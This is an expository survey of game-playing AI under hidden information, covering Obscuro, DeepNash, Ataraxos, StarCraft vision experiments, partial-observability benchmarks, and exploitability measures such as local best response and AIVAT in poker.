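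Most of these states have nothing to do with the real game. A player may be certain that a position is not the true one without being certain that the opponent knows this. Zhang and Sandholm give an example of two quite different positions, each reached after two moves a side, that are connected by nine levels of "I think that you think". A method based on common knowledge would have to work through the whole chain before planning from either position.

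The program Obscuro limits how far it follows the chain of what each player knows about the other's knowledge. It drops a position from its calculations if it can deduce that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled that position out. It keeps positions that the opponent might still think possible, so it can bluff.

Before each move, Obscuro updates a list of every position that fits what it has seen, usually no more than a million. It picks at most a few hundred of these at random and combines them with the continuations it saved from its previous move to form a small game. A version of CFR finds an approximate equilibrium for this game. Obscuro then extends the continuations that look most relevant, solves the game again, and repeats this until time runs out.

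When Obscuro stops looking ahead, it evaluates the positions it has reached with Stockfish 14, an ordinary chess program that assumes both players can see the whole board. This is similar to the error in perfect information Monte Carlo (PIMC), which guesses the hidden state and then plans as if everything were visible. The error probably does less damage here, because Obscuro still has to use the same policy for positions it can't tell apart throughout its own search.

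Dropping positions is not always correct in theory, since a dropped position can affect which move is best, but Zhang and Sandholm report that it often works well in practice. Their previous program, from *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (2021), dropped positions in a similar way but also kept part of its policy fixed from the previous move. Obscuro recalculates that part, and scored 58 per cent against a version of itself that didn't. Obscuro also limits randomising by choosing among at most three moves, and picks a single move unless it judges randomising to be safe. This limit mattered more, as Obscuro scored 70 per cent against a version without it.

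Obscuro won 834 games, drew 33 and lost 133 against the previous program. It won 97 of 100 completed games against people rated 1450 to 2006 on chess.com, and then beat the top-ranked player there 16 to 4. It ran on consumer hardware.

Obscuro still has to store every possible position, which works in fog-of-war chess because the list is usually short enough. It picks among these positions with equal probability, even if reaching some of them would have required unlikely moves by the opponent. Zhang and Sandholm suggest that a model of the opponent could improve the selection.

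### DeepNash: Stratego without search

Stratego has far too many arrangements to list, so DeepMind's program DeepNash does not search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that receives the program's own pieces, the types each piece could still be (given what both players have seen), and the last 40 moves. The network outputs a probability for each move without calculating a belief about the hidden pieces.

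This makes the training method especially important. Self-play tends to go in circles when good play is random. In matching pennies, if the player who wants the coins to match favours heads, the other learns to show tails. The first player then switches to tails, and so on. Perolat and colleagues slow this down with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy:

adjusted reward = reward − η · log( π(*a*) / π_ref(*a*) ) + the same term for the opponent

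Here π(*a*) is the probability of the chosen action under the player's policy, π_ref(*a*) is its probability under the reference policy, and η sets the strength of the penalty. With this reward, learning settles on one pair of policies, which become the new reference policies, and the process repeats.

In one example, both players begin with a reference policy that shows heads 99.9 per cent of the time. Learning first settles with one player showing heads about 90 per cent of the time and the other about 26 per cent. This is not an equilibrium, but repeating the process brings the players to one, where both show heads 50 per cent of the time.

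DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon in April 2022 and placed third there. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

### How Ataraxos works

Ataraxos brought search back to Stratego without listing the possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces. Sokota and colleagues built it from networks trained through self-play, a belief network that predicts the opponent's pieces, and a short search before each move. *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) reports that *Nature* published their paper on 30 September 2026.

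A setup network places the 40 pieces one at a time, and a move network then chooses the moves. The move network also predicts the probabilities of a win, a loss and a draw, so it works as both policy and critic. Both networks began with no knowledge of good play. They trained together because the setups provide the starting positions and the results of the games show which setups work.

Like DeepNash's network, the move network had a penalty to keep self-play stable, but its reference policy never changed. This policy picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for that piece. Over roughly 42,000 rounds of training, the weight of the penalty fell on a fixed schedule from 0.05 to about 0.002. The learning rate, which sets how large the network's changes are, also fell on a fixed schedule, to a twentieth of its starting value.

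The step size has to suit the strength of the penalty. Large steps with a weak penalty can make the two sides' strategies cycle, while small steps with a strong penalty improve the policy very slowly. Sokota and colleagues found that when they reduced the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first but became too predictable to learn much more, and was often easy to exploit. Reducing it too slowly kept the program from ever becoming very strong.

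The belief network was trained last, on games that the other two finished networks played against themselves. It learns to predict the true types of the opponent's hidden pieces from what one player knows. It predicts the pieces one at a time and takes its earlier predictions into account, so it can produce a complete and plausible arrangement, unlike the defogger, which makes separate estimates. For instance, it can learn not to place a second Marshal once it has placed the only one.

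Before each move, Ataraxos searches in four steps:

1. The belief network produces a sample of arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces. The number is about 1,000 divided by the number of legal moves, so 40 arrangements if there are 25 legal moves.
2. Ataraxos tries every legal move in every sampled arrangement. The move network then plays the next 39 moves for both sides.
3. The move network predicts the result from each position reached. The average of these predictions for a legal move is the estimated value of that move.
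4. Ataraxos adjusts its policy for the current position using these values, as if it were doing one more step of training, and picks its move at random from the new probabilities.

The rule for the last step is

π_new(*a*) ∝ [ exp(*q*(*a*)) · ρ(*a*)^α · π(*a*)^β ]^(1/(α + β))

where *q*(*a*) is the estimated value of move *a*, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The move network's original probability is π(*a*), and ρ(*a*) is the probability under the random reference policy. The weights are α = 0.002 and β = 0.02. Suppose there are two moves, which the reference policy rates equally and the move network rates at 60 and 40 per cent. If the search finds that the second move has a chance of winning one percentage point higher, its probability rises from 40 to 63 per cent. If the difference were ten points, Ataraxos would almost always play it.

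The amount of computation this search needs doesn't depend on how many arrangements are possible. The search also largely avoids strategy fusion, the mistake of planning as if a player could act differently in states that look the same to that player. When the move network plays on from a sampled arrangement, it receives only what the player to move would know, so neither side acts as if it could see everything.

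The search assumes that the opponent plays like Ataraxos. The belief network learned only from Ataraxos's own games, and a person may arrange the pieces quite differently. To help with this mismatch, Sokota and colleagues used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the belief network during training.

Sokota and colleagues used Elo ratings to measure what each part adds. The move network alone was rated 2095, and the full search raised this to 2218, a gap at which the version with search would be expected to score about 67 per cent against the version without it. The search reached 2148 when it used beliefs that assumed a randomly playing opponent instead of the learned beliefs. The learned beliefs therefore seem to account for more than half of the gain, though the margins of error overlap slightly. When the search no longer had to stay close to the move network's policy, the rating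 fell to 1733, far below the move network alone. They explain that the search then exploits quirks of the move network that other opponents don't share.

Search also helped against a human in Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces a side. The policy network alone beat Pim Niemeijer, the champion Ataraxos also defeated in the full game, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws. With search added, it won a second series with 31 wins, 14 losses and 5 draws, even though he had already played 50 games against the same setup policy.

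Training the Stratego version of Ataraxos took a week on 16 H100 graphics processors, plus four days on four of them for the belief network. Sokota and colleagues put the cost at less than $8,000, and estimate that DeepNash would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at 2025 prices. Ataraxos learned from about 160 million games, compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash. The two programs never played each other because DeepNash's code no longer works.

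### The same design in Hanabi and dou dizhu

*Hanabi* is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give one another limited hints and try to play the cards in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. A player's own hand is therefore part of the hidden state, and the belief network must infer it from the hints. Sokota and colleagues trained a policy for each number of players in two days on a single graphics processor. The results are averages over at least 10,000 games.

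| Players | Score without search | Score when all players search | Perfect games without search | Perfect games when all players search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.45 | 24.65 | 70% | 78% |
| 3 | 24.61 | 24.86 | 78% | 90% |
| 4 | 24.47 | 24.85 | 69% | 88% |
| 5 | 23.49 | 24.41 | 27% | 58% |

The scores with search set a record for every number of players. Results improved with each additional player who used search. This was not guaranteed, because a player who searches no longer exactly follows the policy used to train the other players' belief networks.

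In dou dizhu, a card game in which a landlord plays against two peasants, Ataraxos beat PerfectDou by an average of 0.199 points a game and DouZero by 0.350. Without search, it beat them by 0.152 and 0.286, so most of its lead came from training. Sokota and colleagues suggest that search is especially useful to the peasants because it helps them coordinate, but the evidence for this is thin. Against the version without search, adding search gained 0.120 points for the peasants and 0.095 for the landlord, a difference well within the margin of error.

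The search in Ataraxos can improve a policy by only a limited amount, because it imitates a single step of training. Deeper searches with more samples made Ataraxos stronger, but Sokota and colleagues expect the gains to stop eventually, no matter how much computation is available. They suggest adding ideas from the search in Obscuro, which keeps solving and extending its small game until time runs out.

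## Measuring what extra sight is worth

The value of extra sight depends on what else changes with it. A finished program that is given the whole map may gain nothing from it, while a program trained with the whole map from the start may play quite differently. An opponent who learns that the program can see the whole map may also change strategy. Researchers account for these changes in different ways, so their results can differ even for the same game.

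### Four measures

The measure that takes the least work is *added input*, in which researchers give a finished agent more information and see how its results change. In the air-or-ground game described earlier, a defender that can't see which attack is coming builds anti-air weapons with probability 6/11 at equilibrium and wins with probability 0.582. If a scout reports what the attacker is building, a defender that keeps the same probabilities gains nothing, but one already programmed to prepare for whatever it sees gains 0.255, as long as the attacker doesn't know about the scout. A small gain from added input can therefore mean that the information is worth little, or only that this agent can't use it.

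*Separate training* means training one agent with the extra information and another without it, then testing both against the same opponents. Each agent can adapt to what it sees, but the result depends heavily on who the opponents are. Suppose an attacker builds air units with probability *q* and never changes this habit. A defender who sees the build wins with probability 0.8 + 0.1*q*. A defender who can't see it, but has learned the habit, always builds the better weapon and wins with probability 0.4 + 0.5*q* or 0.8 − 0.6*q*, whichever is larger. The gain from sight is then

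0.7*q* if *q* is at most 4/11, and 0.4(1 − *q*) if it is more

Sight is worth nothing against an attacker who always builds the same thing. It is worth 0.20 if the attacker builds each type half the time, and its value peaks at 0.255 when *q* = 4/11, the attacker's equilibrium policy. Testing against a predictable opponent can therefore make sight look worthless, because an agent can learn the opponent's habits instead of looking.

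The *equilibrium difference* compares perfect play with and without the information when both sides know who can see what. In the example it is 0.218, compared with 0.255 when the attacker doesn't know about the scout. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the equilibrium difference can't be negative, since a player with extra sight can always ignore it and play as before, though added input has no such guarantee. But researchers can calculate equilibrium values only for fairly small games, and can learn little from them about players who are far from perfect.

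The *shortfall from full sight* is the gap between an agent's results and those of an ideal player who sees everything. A defender who always builds anti-air weapons wins 40 per cent of games once attackers notice, and a defender with a scout wins 80 per cent, so the shortfall is 0.40. Of that 0.40, better play without a scout could recover 0.182, which is the policy's exploitability. No defender can recover the other 0.218 without seeing the attacker's build, so a large shortfall does not prove that an agent plays badly.

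All four measures concern what an agent sees while it plays. The test of AlphaStar's critic measured the effect of extra information during training, and both agents had the same view during their games.

### Removing the fog for a StarCraft bot

In 2018, Synnaeve and colleagues tested how much a bot could gain at most from their defogger, which estimates hidden enemy units. The bot played the original StarCraft with hand-written rules. One module chose which units and buildings to produce, and a tactics module decided where to position the army and when to fight. The researchers gave one or both modules the true numbers of hidden units without changing the rules, then repeated the trial with the defogger's estimates.

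The opponents were six other bots, five of which had won a StarCraft AI competition. The bot played 1,820 games in each setting and won 61 per cent of those with normal vision. The table shows its win rates with extra information.

| Information about hidden units | Tactics only | Production only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True numbers (full vision) | 57% | 66% | 72% |
| Defogger, present moment | 57% | 62% | 59% |
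| Defogger, 5 seconds ahead | 61% | 66% | 61% |
| Defogger, 30 seconds ahead | 50% | 59% | 49% |

With this many games, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about three percentage points between two settings. The 11-point gain from full vision in both modules is clearly real, and the 4-point loss from full vision in tactics alone probably is too. But in the games where the bot concentrated on its economy first and faced four Terran opponents, full vision in tactics raised the win rate slightly, from 59 to 61 per cent.

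Even for one bot against one set of opponents, the value of full vision in the tactics module depends on whether the production module has it too. Giving the tactics module full vision reduced performance by 4 points when the production module had normal vision, but improved it by 6 points when the production module also had full vision.

True information can make a bot worse because its designers tuned its rules to win under the fog. Suppose a bot attacks once its army is one and a half times as large as the enemy army it knows of. If the fog usually hides a third of the enemy's units, the bot knows of only 20 when the enemy has 30, and it attacks once it has 30 of its own. With the fog removed, the same rule makes it wait until it has 45, and the enemy may have grown or attacked by then. The factor of one and a half worked only because it made up for units the bot couldn't see. A bot with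 a fixed rule to scout also wastes the extra information, because it keeps sending workers across the map to find out what it already knows.

The trial's full vision was also inexact, because Synnaeve and colleagues placed each hidden unit at the centre of its map square to match the format of the defogger's estimates. This placement makes no difference to production decisions, which depend mainly on how many units of each type the enemy has. In tactics, it could make an enemy army seem out of range when it was about to attack.

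The defogger's estimates also caused a problem because they fluctuated from moment to moment. Synnaeve and colleagues explain that a low estimate sends the army into battle and a high one soon afterwards makes it retreat, so it loses units for nothing. Production suffers less because errors in different directions even out over time. With estimates for five seconds ahead, the production module did as well as with the true numbers. When both modules used the same estimates, the bot won no more often than with normal vision.

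This bot could have gained more than 11 points from full vision if someone had adapted its rules to use it. But its opponents did not know that it could see them. If they had, they might have relied less on surprise, which would have reduced the gain.

### AlphaStar with and without a camera

Vinyals and colleagues on the AlphaStar team measured the value of a smaller advantage by comparing an agent that had to move a camera with one that received full details of every visible unit on the map. The fog stayed in place for both agents, so neither saw the full game state. Both played Protoss and had learned only by imitating human games, without the reinforcement learning that later made AlphaStar much stronger. Against the game's built-in Elite bot, the agent without a camera won 96 per cent of its games and the agent with one won 87 per cent.

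The camera raised the share of games lost by nine percentage points, from 4 to 13 per cent, more than tripling it. On the usual Elo scale, the difference is about 220 points. If that gap held in games between the two agents, the one without a camera would win about 78 per cent of them. That is a big assumption in StarCraft, where a strategy may do well against one opponent and badly against another.

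The same two percentages appear elsewhere in the paper for a different experiment. Training the imitation agent further on 16,000 games won by very strong players raised its win rate against the Elite bot from 87 to 96 per cent in Protoss against Protoss. Against this opponent, removing the camera seems to have helped about as much as this extra training.

Elite, the strongest built-in level that doesn't cheat, is too weak to measure differences between top agents well. (Some researchers call it "very hard", because the game and its programming tools use different names.) In the AlphaStar team's internal ratings, Elite scored 603, the easiest bot scored 418, and an agent trained with reinforcement learning in a reduced version of the full system scored 1540. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) mentions that some players place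 Elite in the Silver or Gold league, the second and third lowest of seven.

The comparison could understate the camera's effect at the top level. A professional can attack several places at once, and a camera limits a player most when they have to choose where to look. The agent without a camera also learned by imitating people who had to use one. If a human missed an attack on a distant base because the screen showed something else, the agent learned to miss it too, even though it received all the details. Training an agent to win with a no-camera view would give it an incentive to use everything it received.

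It could also overstate the effect, because the agent with a camera had only copied human camera movements and had not yet learned from its own results where it was useful to look. Part of the difference may come from limits on what the agent could do rather than what it could see, since moving the camera took the place of another action and the agent could construct buildings only inside the camera's window.

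Other evidence from the project is mixed. In its 2019 announcement, DeepMind described an agent with a camera, trained further through reinforcement learning, as almost as strong as one without, but it based this on internal ratings, not on games against professionals. An early prototype with a camera lost to the professional player MaNa, whom the version without one had beaten, but this was a single game. The figures of 96 and 87 per cent show that the camera mattered to a moderately strong agent facing a weak bot. They are a poor guide to how many more games AlphaStar would have lost to the best humans with a camera than without one.

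### Opponents that see through the fog

A program that beats an opponent with full-state access may seem to have overcome a large handicap. *TStarBots* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2018) presented two StarCraft II programs from the Chinese company Tencent that beat all ten levels of the built-in opponent, including the three that cheat. The first, TStarBot1, learned by reinforcement learning to choose among 165 predefined "macro actions", such as constructing a particular building or attacking one zone of the map from another. The second followed hand-written rules. Both played Zerg against Zerg on a single map.

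Sun and colleagues also recorded roughly how many game frames TStarBot1 needed in training before it won at least 75 per cent of its games against different levels:

| Built-in level | Extra help for the opponent | Training frames needed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (2) | None | 30 million |
| Hard (4) | None | 250 million |
| VeryHard (6) | None | 800 million |
| CheatResources (9) | Full vision and extra income | 2,000 million |
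| CheatInsane (10) | Full vision and still more income | 3,500 million |

The rise from 800 to 2,000 million frames may not be due only to the opponent seeing the whole map, because the level 9 opponent also has extra income and its rules may be better than those at level 6. The last step, from 2,000 to 3,500 million, can't be due to sight, because both opponents see the whole map. The most useful comparison would be between Elite at level 7, which has no extra help, and level 8, which adds only vision, but the published training figures include neither.

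Extra income can easily hide the effect of extra sight, because an opponent with more income can build a larger army and win without using what it sees. *Approximation Models of Combat in StarCraft 2* (2014) reports that the "insane" opponent's workers bring back 40 per cent more minerals on each trip. When a normal player has collected 1,000 minerals, an insane opponent with equally busy workers has collected 1,400, and the additional 400 would cover the mineral cost of five Roaches, a common Zerg ground unit.

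To separate the effects of extra sight and faster income, researchers would need to test the same opponent with neither advantage, with each one alone and with both. Testing both together matters because the advantages may strengthen each other, just as sight in the defogger team's two modules did. Green Tea AI, a fan-made opponent described in *Approximation Models of Combat in StarCraft 2*, would allow part of this test because it reveals the map to itself at every level but gathers resources faster only at the higher ones.

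TStarBot1's network had no recurrent memory of enemy sightings, only a record of its own recent actions. It could still beat opponents that saw the whole map, probably because it had trained against those same opponents and learned what they usually do. A defender doesn't need to scout an attacker who always builds ground units. Sun and colleagues cite forum discussions that place the level 10 opponent in the Platinum or Diamond league, roughly between the top 50 and the top 30 per cent of ranked players. Beating it was a real advance for learning programs in 2018, but the result is weak evidence about the value of sight in strong play.

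Training against such opponents can also teach bad habits, because hiding something from an opponent that sees everything never works. In the air-or-ground game, an attacker who trains only against a defender with a scout learns to build ground units every time, which a defender without a scout can easily exploit. Vinyals and colleagues similarly complain that StarCraft bots that view the entire map "invalidate certain strategies".

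Testing on a public ranking avoids these problems if the humans there play under the same fog. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka and Schmid, ICML 2026) describes a program for an online strategy game in which players try to capture the enemy's hidden general. The program reached first place among more than 5,000 players. The project's website, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, reports 199 wins and 70 losses against the top two humans. These results measure the program's strength much better than wins over a scripted opponent would. To measure the value of sight, the researchers would still have to enter a second version with a different view.

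### Checking whether a benchmark hides anything important

A game can hide information without testing how well an agent copes without it. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a widely used set of small StarCraft II battles in which a separate agent controls each unit and sees only what is near that unit. *SMACv2* (2022) tested whether agents needed these observations by using policies that received only the time elapsed since the battle began. These policies still won a substantial share of games in many of the battles. The battles started in much the same way each time, so the agents could learn a fixed sequence of actions that usually worked. The new version of the benchmark therefore varies the units and their starting positions.

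If a policy that sees nothing does well, extra sight can't add much. But if it does badly, this shows only that observations matter, not that anything important is hidden. For example, a chess program that could see only the clock would lose almost every game, even though chess has no hidden information.

*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls a task *memory-improvable* if agents with more information about the state do better than agents with less, when other factors are roughly equal. A good memory might let an agent with less information close some or all of the performance gap. The paper's benchmark, POBAX, contains only tasks with such a gap.

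They illustrate the idea with three versions of Battleship, a game in which a player fires at squares on a grid to sink hidden ships. In the first version, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit. In the second, it sees a record of all its hits and misses. In the third, it also sees the ships. In a simplified case, a single ship covers one square of a 5 by 5 grid. An agent without memory can do no better than fire at random, and needs 25 shots on average to hit the ship. An agent with a record needs 13 on average because it never fires at the same square twice, and an agent that sees the ship needs only one.

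Memory can save 12 shots here, but no agent can save the remaining 12 without seeing the ship. Tao and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that an agent without full sight often can't reach the best full-sight score. For their 10 by 10 version with four ships, they used a fairer ceiling, the average score of the best policy for a player who can't see the ships but reasons correctly about where they might be.

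The simplified game also shows why the SMACv2 test is still useful. An agent that knows only the time could fire at the squares in order and would also need 13 shots on average. The game is memory-improvable, but the agent can use the time instead of memory and never needs an observation. With longer ships, knowing the time is no longer enough, because a hit shows that the neighbouring squares are worth trying next.

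The difficult part of Tao and colleagues' definition is the condition "other factors roughly equal". They trained simulated walking robots on 30 runs of each task, with either the joint positions or the joint velocities hidden. Agents with a recurrent network and partial information often did better than agents with the full state and no memory. This was probably due to the type of network rather than any benefit from hiding information, and the agents' main difficulty was probably something other than missing information. A fair test of sight has to compare agents with the same kind of network.

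Training settings also affect performance. In a maze task, Tao and colleagues ran 256 parallel copies of the task instead of 64, with the same total experience, and results generally improved. Wider networks also did better for a walking robot given only velocity information, though each increase in width helped less than the one before. Adjusting such settings for only one agent can therefore create or hide a performance gap, regardless of what each agent sees.

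With these settings fixed for each task, Tao and colleagues tested three learning methods with memory on tasks that included Battleship, mazes and robots controlled from camera images. All three did better than agents without memory and worse than the agents or calculated policies that served as ceilings, as expected if memory is making up for some of the missing information. Designers can also create a gap between agents without memory and the ceiling by hiding more information. In *Crafter*, a survival game in which agents collect materials and make tools, the researchers removed the agent's list of possessions from the screen, so the agent had to remember what it was carrying. The ceiling was an agent that could see the list but still not the whole world.

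POBAX leaves out tasks whose main difficulty is an unknown opponent, so it doesn't test the kind of hidden information that matters most in poker or StarCraft. The same approach could work in those games, but researchers would have to choose the opponents as carefully as the network settings.

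## What counts as a strong player when information is hidden

In the air-or-ground game, a defender who always builds anti-air weapons wins 90 per cent of games against an attacker who always builds air units. Suppose four in five attackers always build air units and the fifth always builds ground units. The defender then wins 80 per cent of games against the whole group, while the equilibrium policy wins only 58.2 per cent. A ranking based on these win rates would put the predictable defender first. But an attacker who knows the defender's strategy builds ground units every time, and the defender then wins only 40 per cent of games.

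A strong player can mean one who wins often against a given field, or one who is hard to exploit. A player's win rate, whether high or modest, is no evidence of how hard it is to exploit. Even the equilibrium defender never wins more than 58.2 per cent. In larger games, weak players also make mistakes that lose against any sensible policy, so an equilibrium policy gains from them.

### Defining exploitability

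In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the exploitability of a policy π is

exploitability(π) = *v*\* − min *u*(π, σ)

Here *v*\* is the average result when both sides play an equilibrium, and *u*(π, σ) is the average result of π against an opponent's policy σ. The minimum is over all policies σ, so it is π's average result against the best reply to it. For the defender who always builds anti-air weapons, the formula gives the 0.182 found earlier.

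*StratFormer* (2026), which is about programs that adapt to their opponents, uses an equivalent definition and warns that a best reply can itself be very exploitable. The attacker who always builds ground units is an example. If the defender switches to anti-ground weapons, the defender wins 80 per cent of games, so this attacker's exploitability is 0.218, which is more than the 0.182 there was to gain.

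Researchers often report one number for a pair of policies, one for each side. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, use the average over the two sides:

exploitability(π₁, π₂) = [ max *u*(π₁′, π₂) − min *u*(π₁, π₂′) ] / 2

Here *u* is now the first player's result, and π₁′ and π₂′ are any policies the players might switch to. The formula gives zero exactly when the pair of policies is an equilibrium. If the anti-air defender faces an attacker who uses the equilibrium policy, the two terms are 0.582 and 0.4, and the exploitability is 0.091. Other papers don't divide by two and call the total *NashConv*, which is 0.182 here, so figures from different papers can differ by a factor of two for the same policies.

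A player with zero exploitability who takes each side half the time can't lose on average to anyone. This guarantee doesn't hold in games with three or more players, where the others can hurt a player who sticks to an equilibrium policy. A cooperative game such as Hanabi has no opponents, so the score is the natural measure.

### Computing the best reply

If the game is small enough, a computer can find the exact best reply to the tested policy by working backwards from the end. The tested policy is fixed, so the computer can treat its moves as chance events with known probabilities. At each of the opponent's last decisions, the computer takes the positions the opponent can't tell apart and weights each by how likely chance and the tested policy are to lead there. It picks the action with the best weighted average result, then repeats this for earlier decisions, back to the start of the game.

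The best reply must use the same action in every state of an information set, since the player cannot tell those states apart. Otherwise the test would let the opponent see the full state and make every policy look exploitable. An attacker who could see the defender's weapons would hold even the equilibrium defender to 30.9 per cent, and the measured exploitability would be 0.273 when the true figure is zero. *NashDreamer* (2026), which presents a learning method for such games, describes this precaution for simultaneous moves, where the calculation lets one player move first but hides that move from the other.

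Leduc hold'em, a toy version of poker that researchers have long used for these tests, has 936 information sets. Rudolph and colleagues think success in such tiny games is a poor guide, because a program keeps meeting the same few situations and only has to learn them precisely, while in a large game it has to play well in situations it has never seen. They therefore wrote fast software for five bigger games, including versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. These games have about 6 to 27 million information sets each, and one calculation takes 30 to 90 seconds.

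Programs that search during play are harder to test, because exploitability describes a fixed policy and a program's search at one move can affect its later moves. *Student of Games* (2021), which describes one program for games with and without hidden information, runs the search at every public position in order from the start of the game. It then combines the results into one complete policy and measures that policy's exploitability. Repeating this with different random numbers gives a range of values, and a narrow range suggests an accurate estimate. In two small games, more training and more search both made the program less exploitable.

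### Local best response

The best reply to a program's strategy can be calculated exactly in limit Texas hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet, but not in the far larger no-limit game. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) therefore introduces *local best response*, a method that approximates the best reply.

This opponent can look up the tested program's probabilities for every hand it might hold. It starts by treating all possible hands as equally likely and updates this belief by Bayes's rule after each of the program's actions. To choose its own action, it looks one move ahead. It assumes that the program will either fold at once or that both players will add no more money after this move. If calling would cost nothing, the value of a bet of size *b* into a pot of size *P* is

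*f* · *P* + (1 − *f*) · [ *w* · (*P* + *b*) − (1 − *w*) · *b* ]

where *f* is the probability that the program folds and *w* is the probability of beating the hands with which it doesn't. Suppose the pot is 10 chips, the bet is 10, the program folds half the time, and *w* is 0.35. Betting is then worth 5 + 0.5 × (7 − 6.5) = 5.25 chips. If the opponent would win 47.5 per cent of the time by checking to the end, checking is worth 4.75, so it bets.

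Local best response follows the rules of poker, so on average it can't win more than the true best reply would. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on what the tested program could lose. The table shows these winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand for four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition and a fifth that Lisý and Bowling tested for comparison.

| Program | Opponent may only fold or call | Opponent may also bet the pot or everything, in the last two rounds | Opponent has 56 betting options, in the last two rounds |
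|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Program that distinguishes every hand | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

A player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand. All four competition programs therefore lost at least four times as much to this simple opponent as they would have lost by folding every hand. In the 2016 competition, however, fewer than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand separated the top three programs in their matches with one another. Slumbot came second and Act1 third. Lisý and Bowling did not test the winner, but expected it to be highly exploitable too. The programs in the competition shared the same kind of weakness and hardly ever took advantage of it.

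The main cause was that the programs grouped similar hands together and played them all alike, to make the game small enough to solve. The fifth program did not do this, but its strategy covered only a few bet sizes. It did well when its opponent used similar sizes, but lost heavily to unfamiliar ones.

The fifth program also shows how misleading a lower bound can be. With a few bet sizes allowed, local best response lost 536 against it, even though a full calculation with the same bet sizes showed that the program can be exploited for 90. Local best response is also greedy. Against Hyperborean 2013, with all 56 options, it won only 619 when it could bet from the first round, because it bet large amounts before it had learned much about the program's hand. Forcing it to wait before betting raised its winnings to 5,062.

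Measured by local best response, Act1 was the least exploitable of the four competition programs, but it had lost to Slumbot in the competition. Lisý and Bowling warn that local best response may not predict the result of a match between two programs, and that match results may not predict local best response. They conclude that getting close to equilibrium play requires a new approach. Both also worked on DeepStack, which does not group hands together during play as those programs did.

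### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

Another way to approximate the best reply is to train a program solely to beat the one being tested. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this for Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The trained opponents won about 1 unit a round against a version of Solly that had trained for only 10,000 steps, and about 0.25 units against much later versions. These figures are again only lower bounds on what the best reply would win. The later versions were probably harder to exploit, but the trained opponents may also have missed weaknesses that were difficult to find. Rubin's test of two card-game programs, described earlier, has the same limitation.

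Even so, these tests reveal much more than matches against familiar opponents do. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that fixed opponents "can reward brittle agents", which exploit one opponent's quirks but remain vulnerable themselves.

### What exact measurement changed

For about a decade, many researchers believed that ordinary policy-gradient methods failed in games with hidden information, and designed more complicated methods based on game theory. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that the ordinary methods had only been badly tuned. This was hard to settle through matches between programs, because program A can beat B and B can beat C, while C beats A.

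The researchers compared seven methods on their five games. Three were policy-gradient methods, including PPO, which is standard for single-agent tasks. The other four included one that trains against an average of past policies, one based on counterfactual regret minimisation, and R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash. For each method in each game, the researchers tried 50 combinations of settings, with three runs of each. They then gave each of the five best combinations ten new runs, so that a lucky first run could not decide the result. In total, they did 7,000 runs.

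None of the four specialised methods did better than the policy-gradient methods. Two of them sometimes came close, and the other two were mostly far behind. Matches between the trained programs ranked the methods in a similar order, so the two notions of strength largely agreed in these games.

Rudolph and colleagues had predicted this result, and several of them also worked on Ataraxos, whose search uses an update from one of the winning methods. They acknowledge that readers should look closely at how they tuned the rival methods, and they published the details so that readers can do so. The other limits they list are that four of the five games are fairly similar, that the study included only one version of each kind of specialised method, and that training stopped after 10 million steps, when the programs still seemed to be improving.

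More recently, *NashDreamer* used Rudolph and colleagues' software for one of its games. Fan and Farina tested VRPO, which is itself a policy-gradient method, by computing its exact exploitability. For dou dizhu they had to rely on matches between programs, which remain the standard test in games of that size.

### Luck, randomising and the number of games

Matches in games with hidden information also need to be long. A player can win or lose 200 big blinds in a single hand of no-limit hold'em, while a sizeable lead is only 0.05 big blinds per hand. If the result of one hand has a standard deviation of 25 big blinds, the standard error of the average over *n* hands is 25/√*n*. For a lead of 0.05 to be twice the standard error, *n* has to be (2 × 25 / 0.05)², or one million hands. In the match that showed Libratus to be better than top professionals, four of them played in parallel from morning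 to evening for 20 days, for a prize pool of $200,000, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026).

*AIVAT* (2016) describes a way to remove much of the luck from poker results. Suppose each player has put 100 chips into the pot, one card is still to come, and the program has an 80 per cent chance of winning. Its expected result is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 chips. If the card is bad, the program loses 100, which is 160 less than expected. AIVAT adds back these 160 chips as bad luck, giving a corrected result of 60. If the card is good, the program wins 100, and AIVAT subtracts 40, which again gives 60.

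The corrections average out to zero because the probability of each card is known. The method therefore stays unbiased even if it estimates the value of positions poorly, though it then removes less of the luck. AIVAT makes similar corrections for the program's own random choices. Because the opponent can't see the program's cards, and so would have acted the same way if the program had held other ones, AIVAT can also average the result over every hand the program might have held, weighting each by how likely the program would have been to play it the same way. AIVAT can't correct for a human's choices because their probabilities are unknown.

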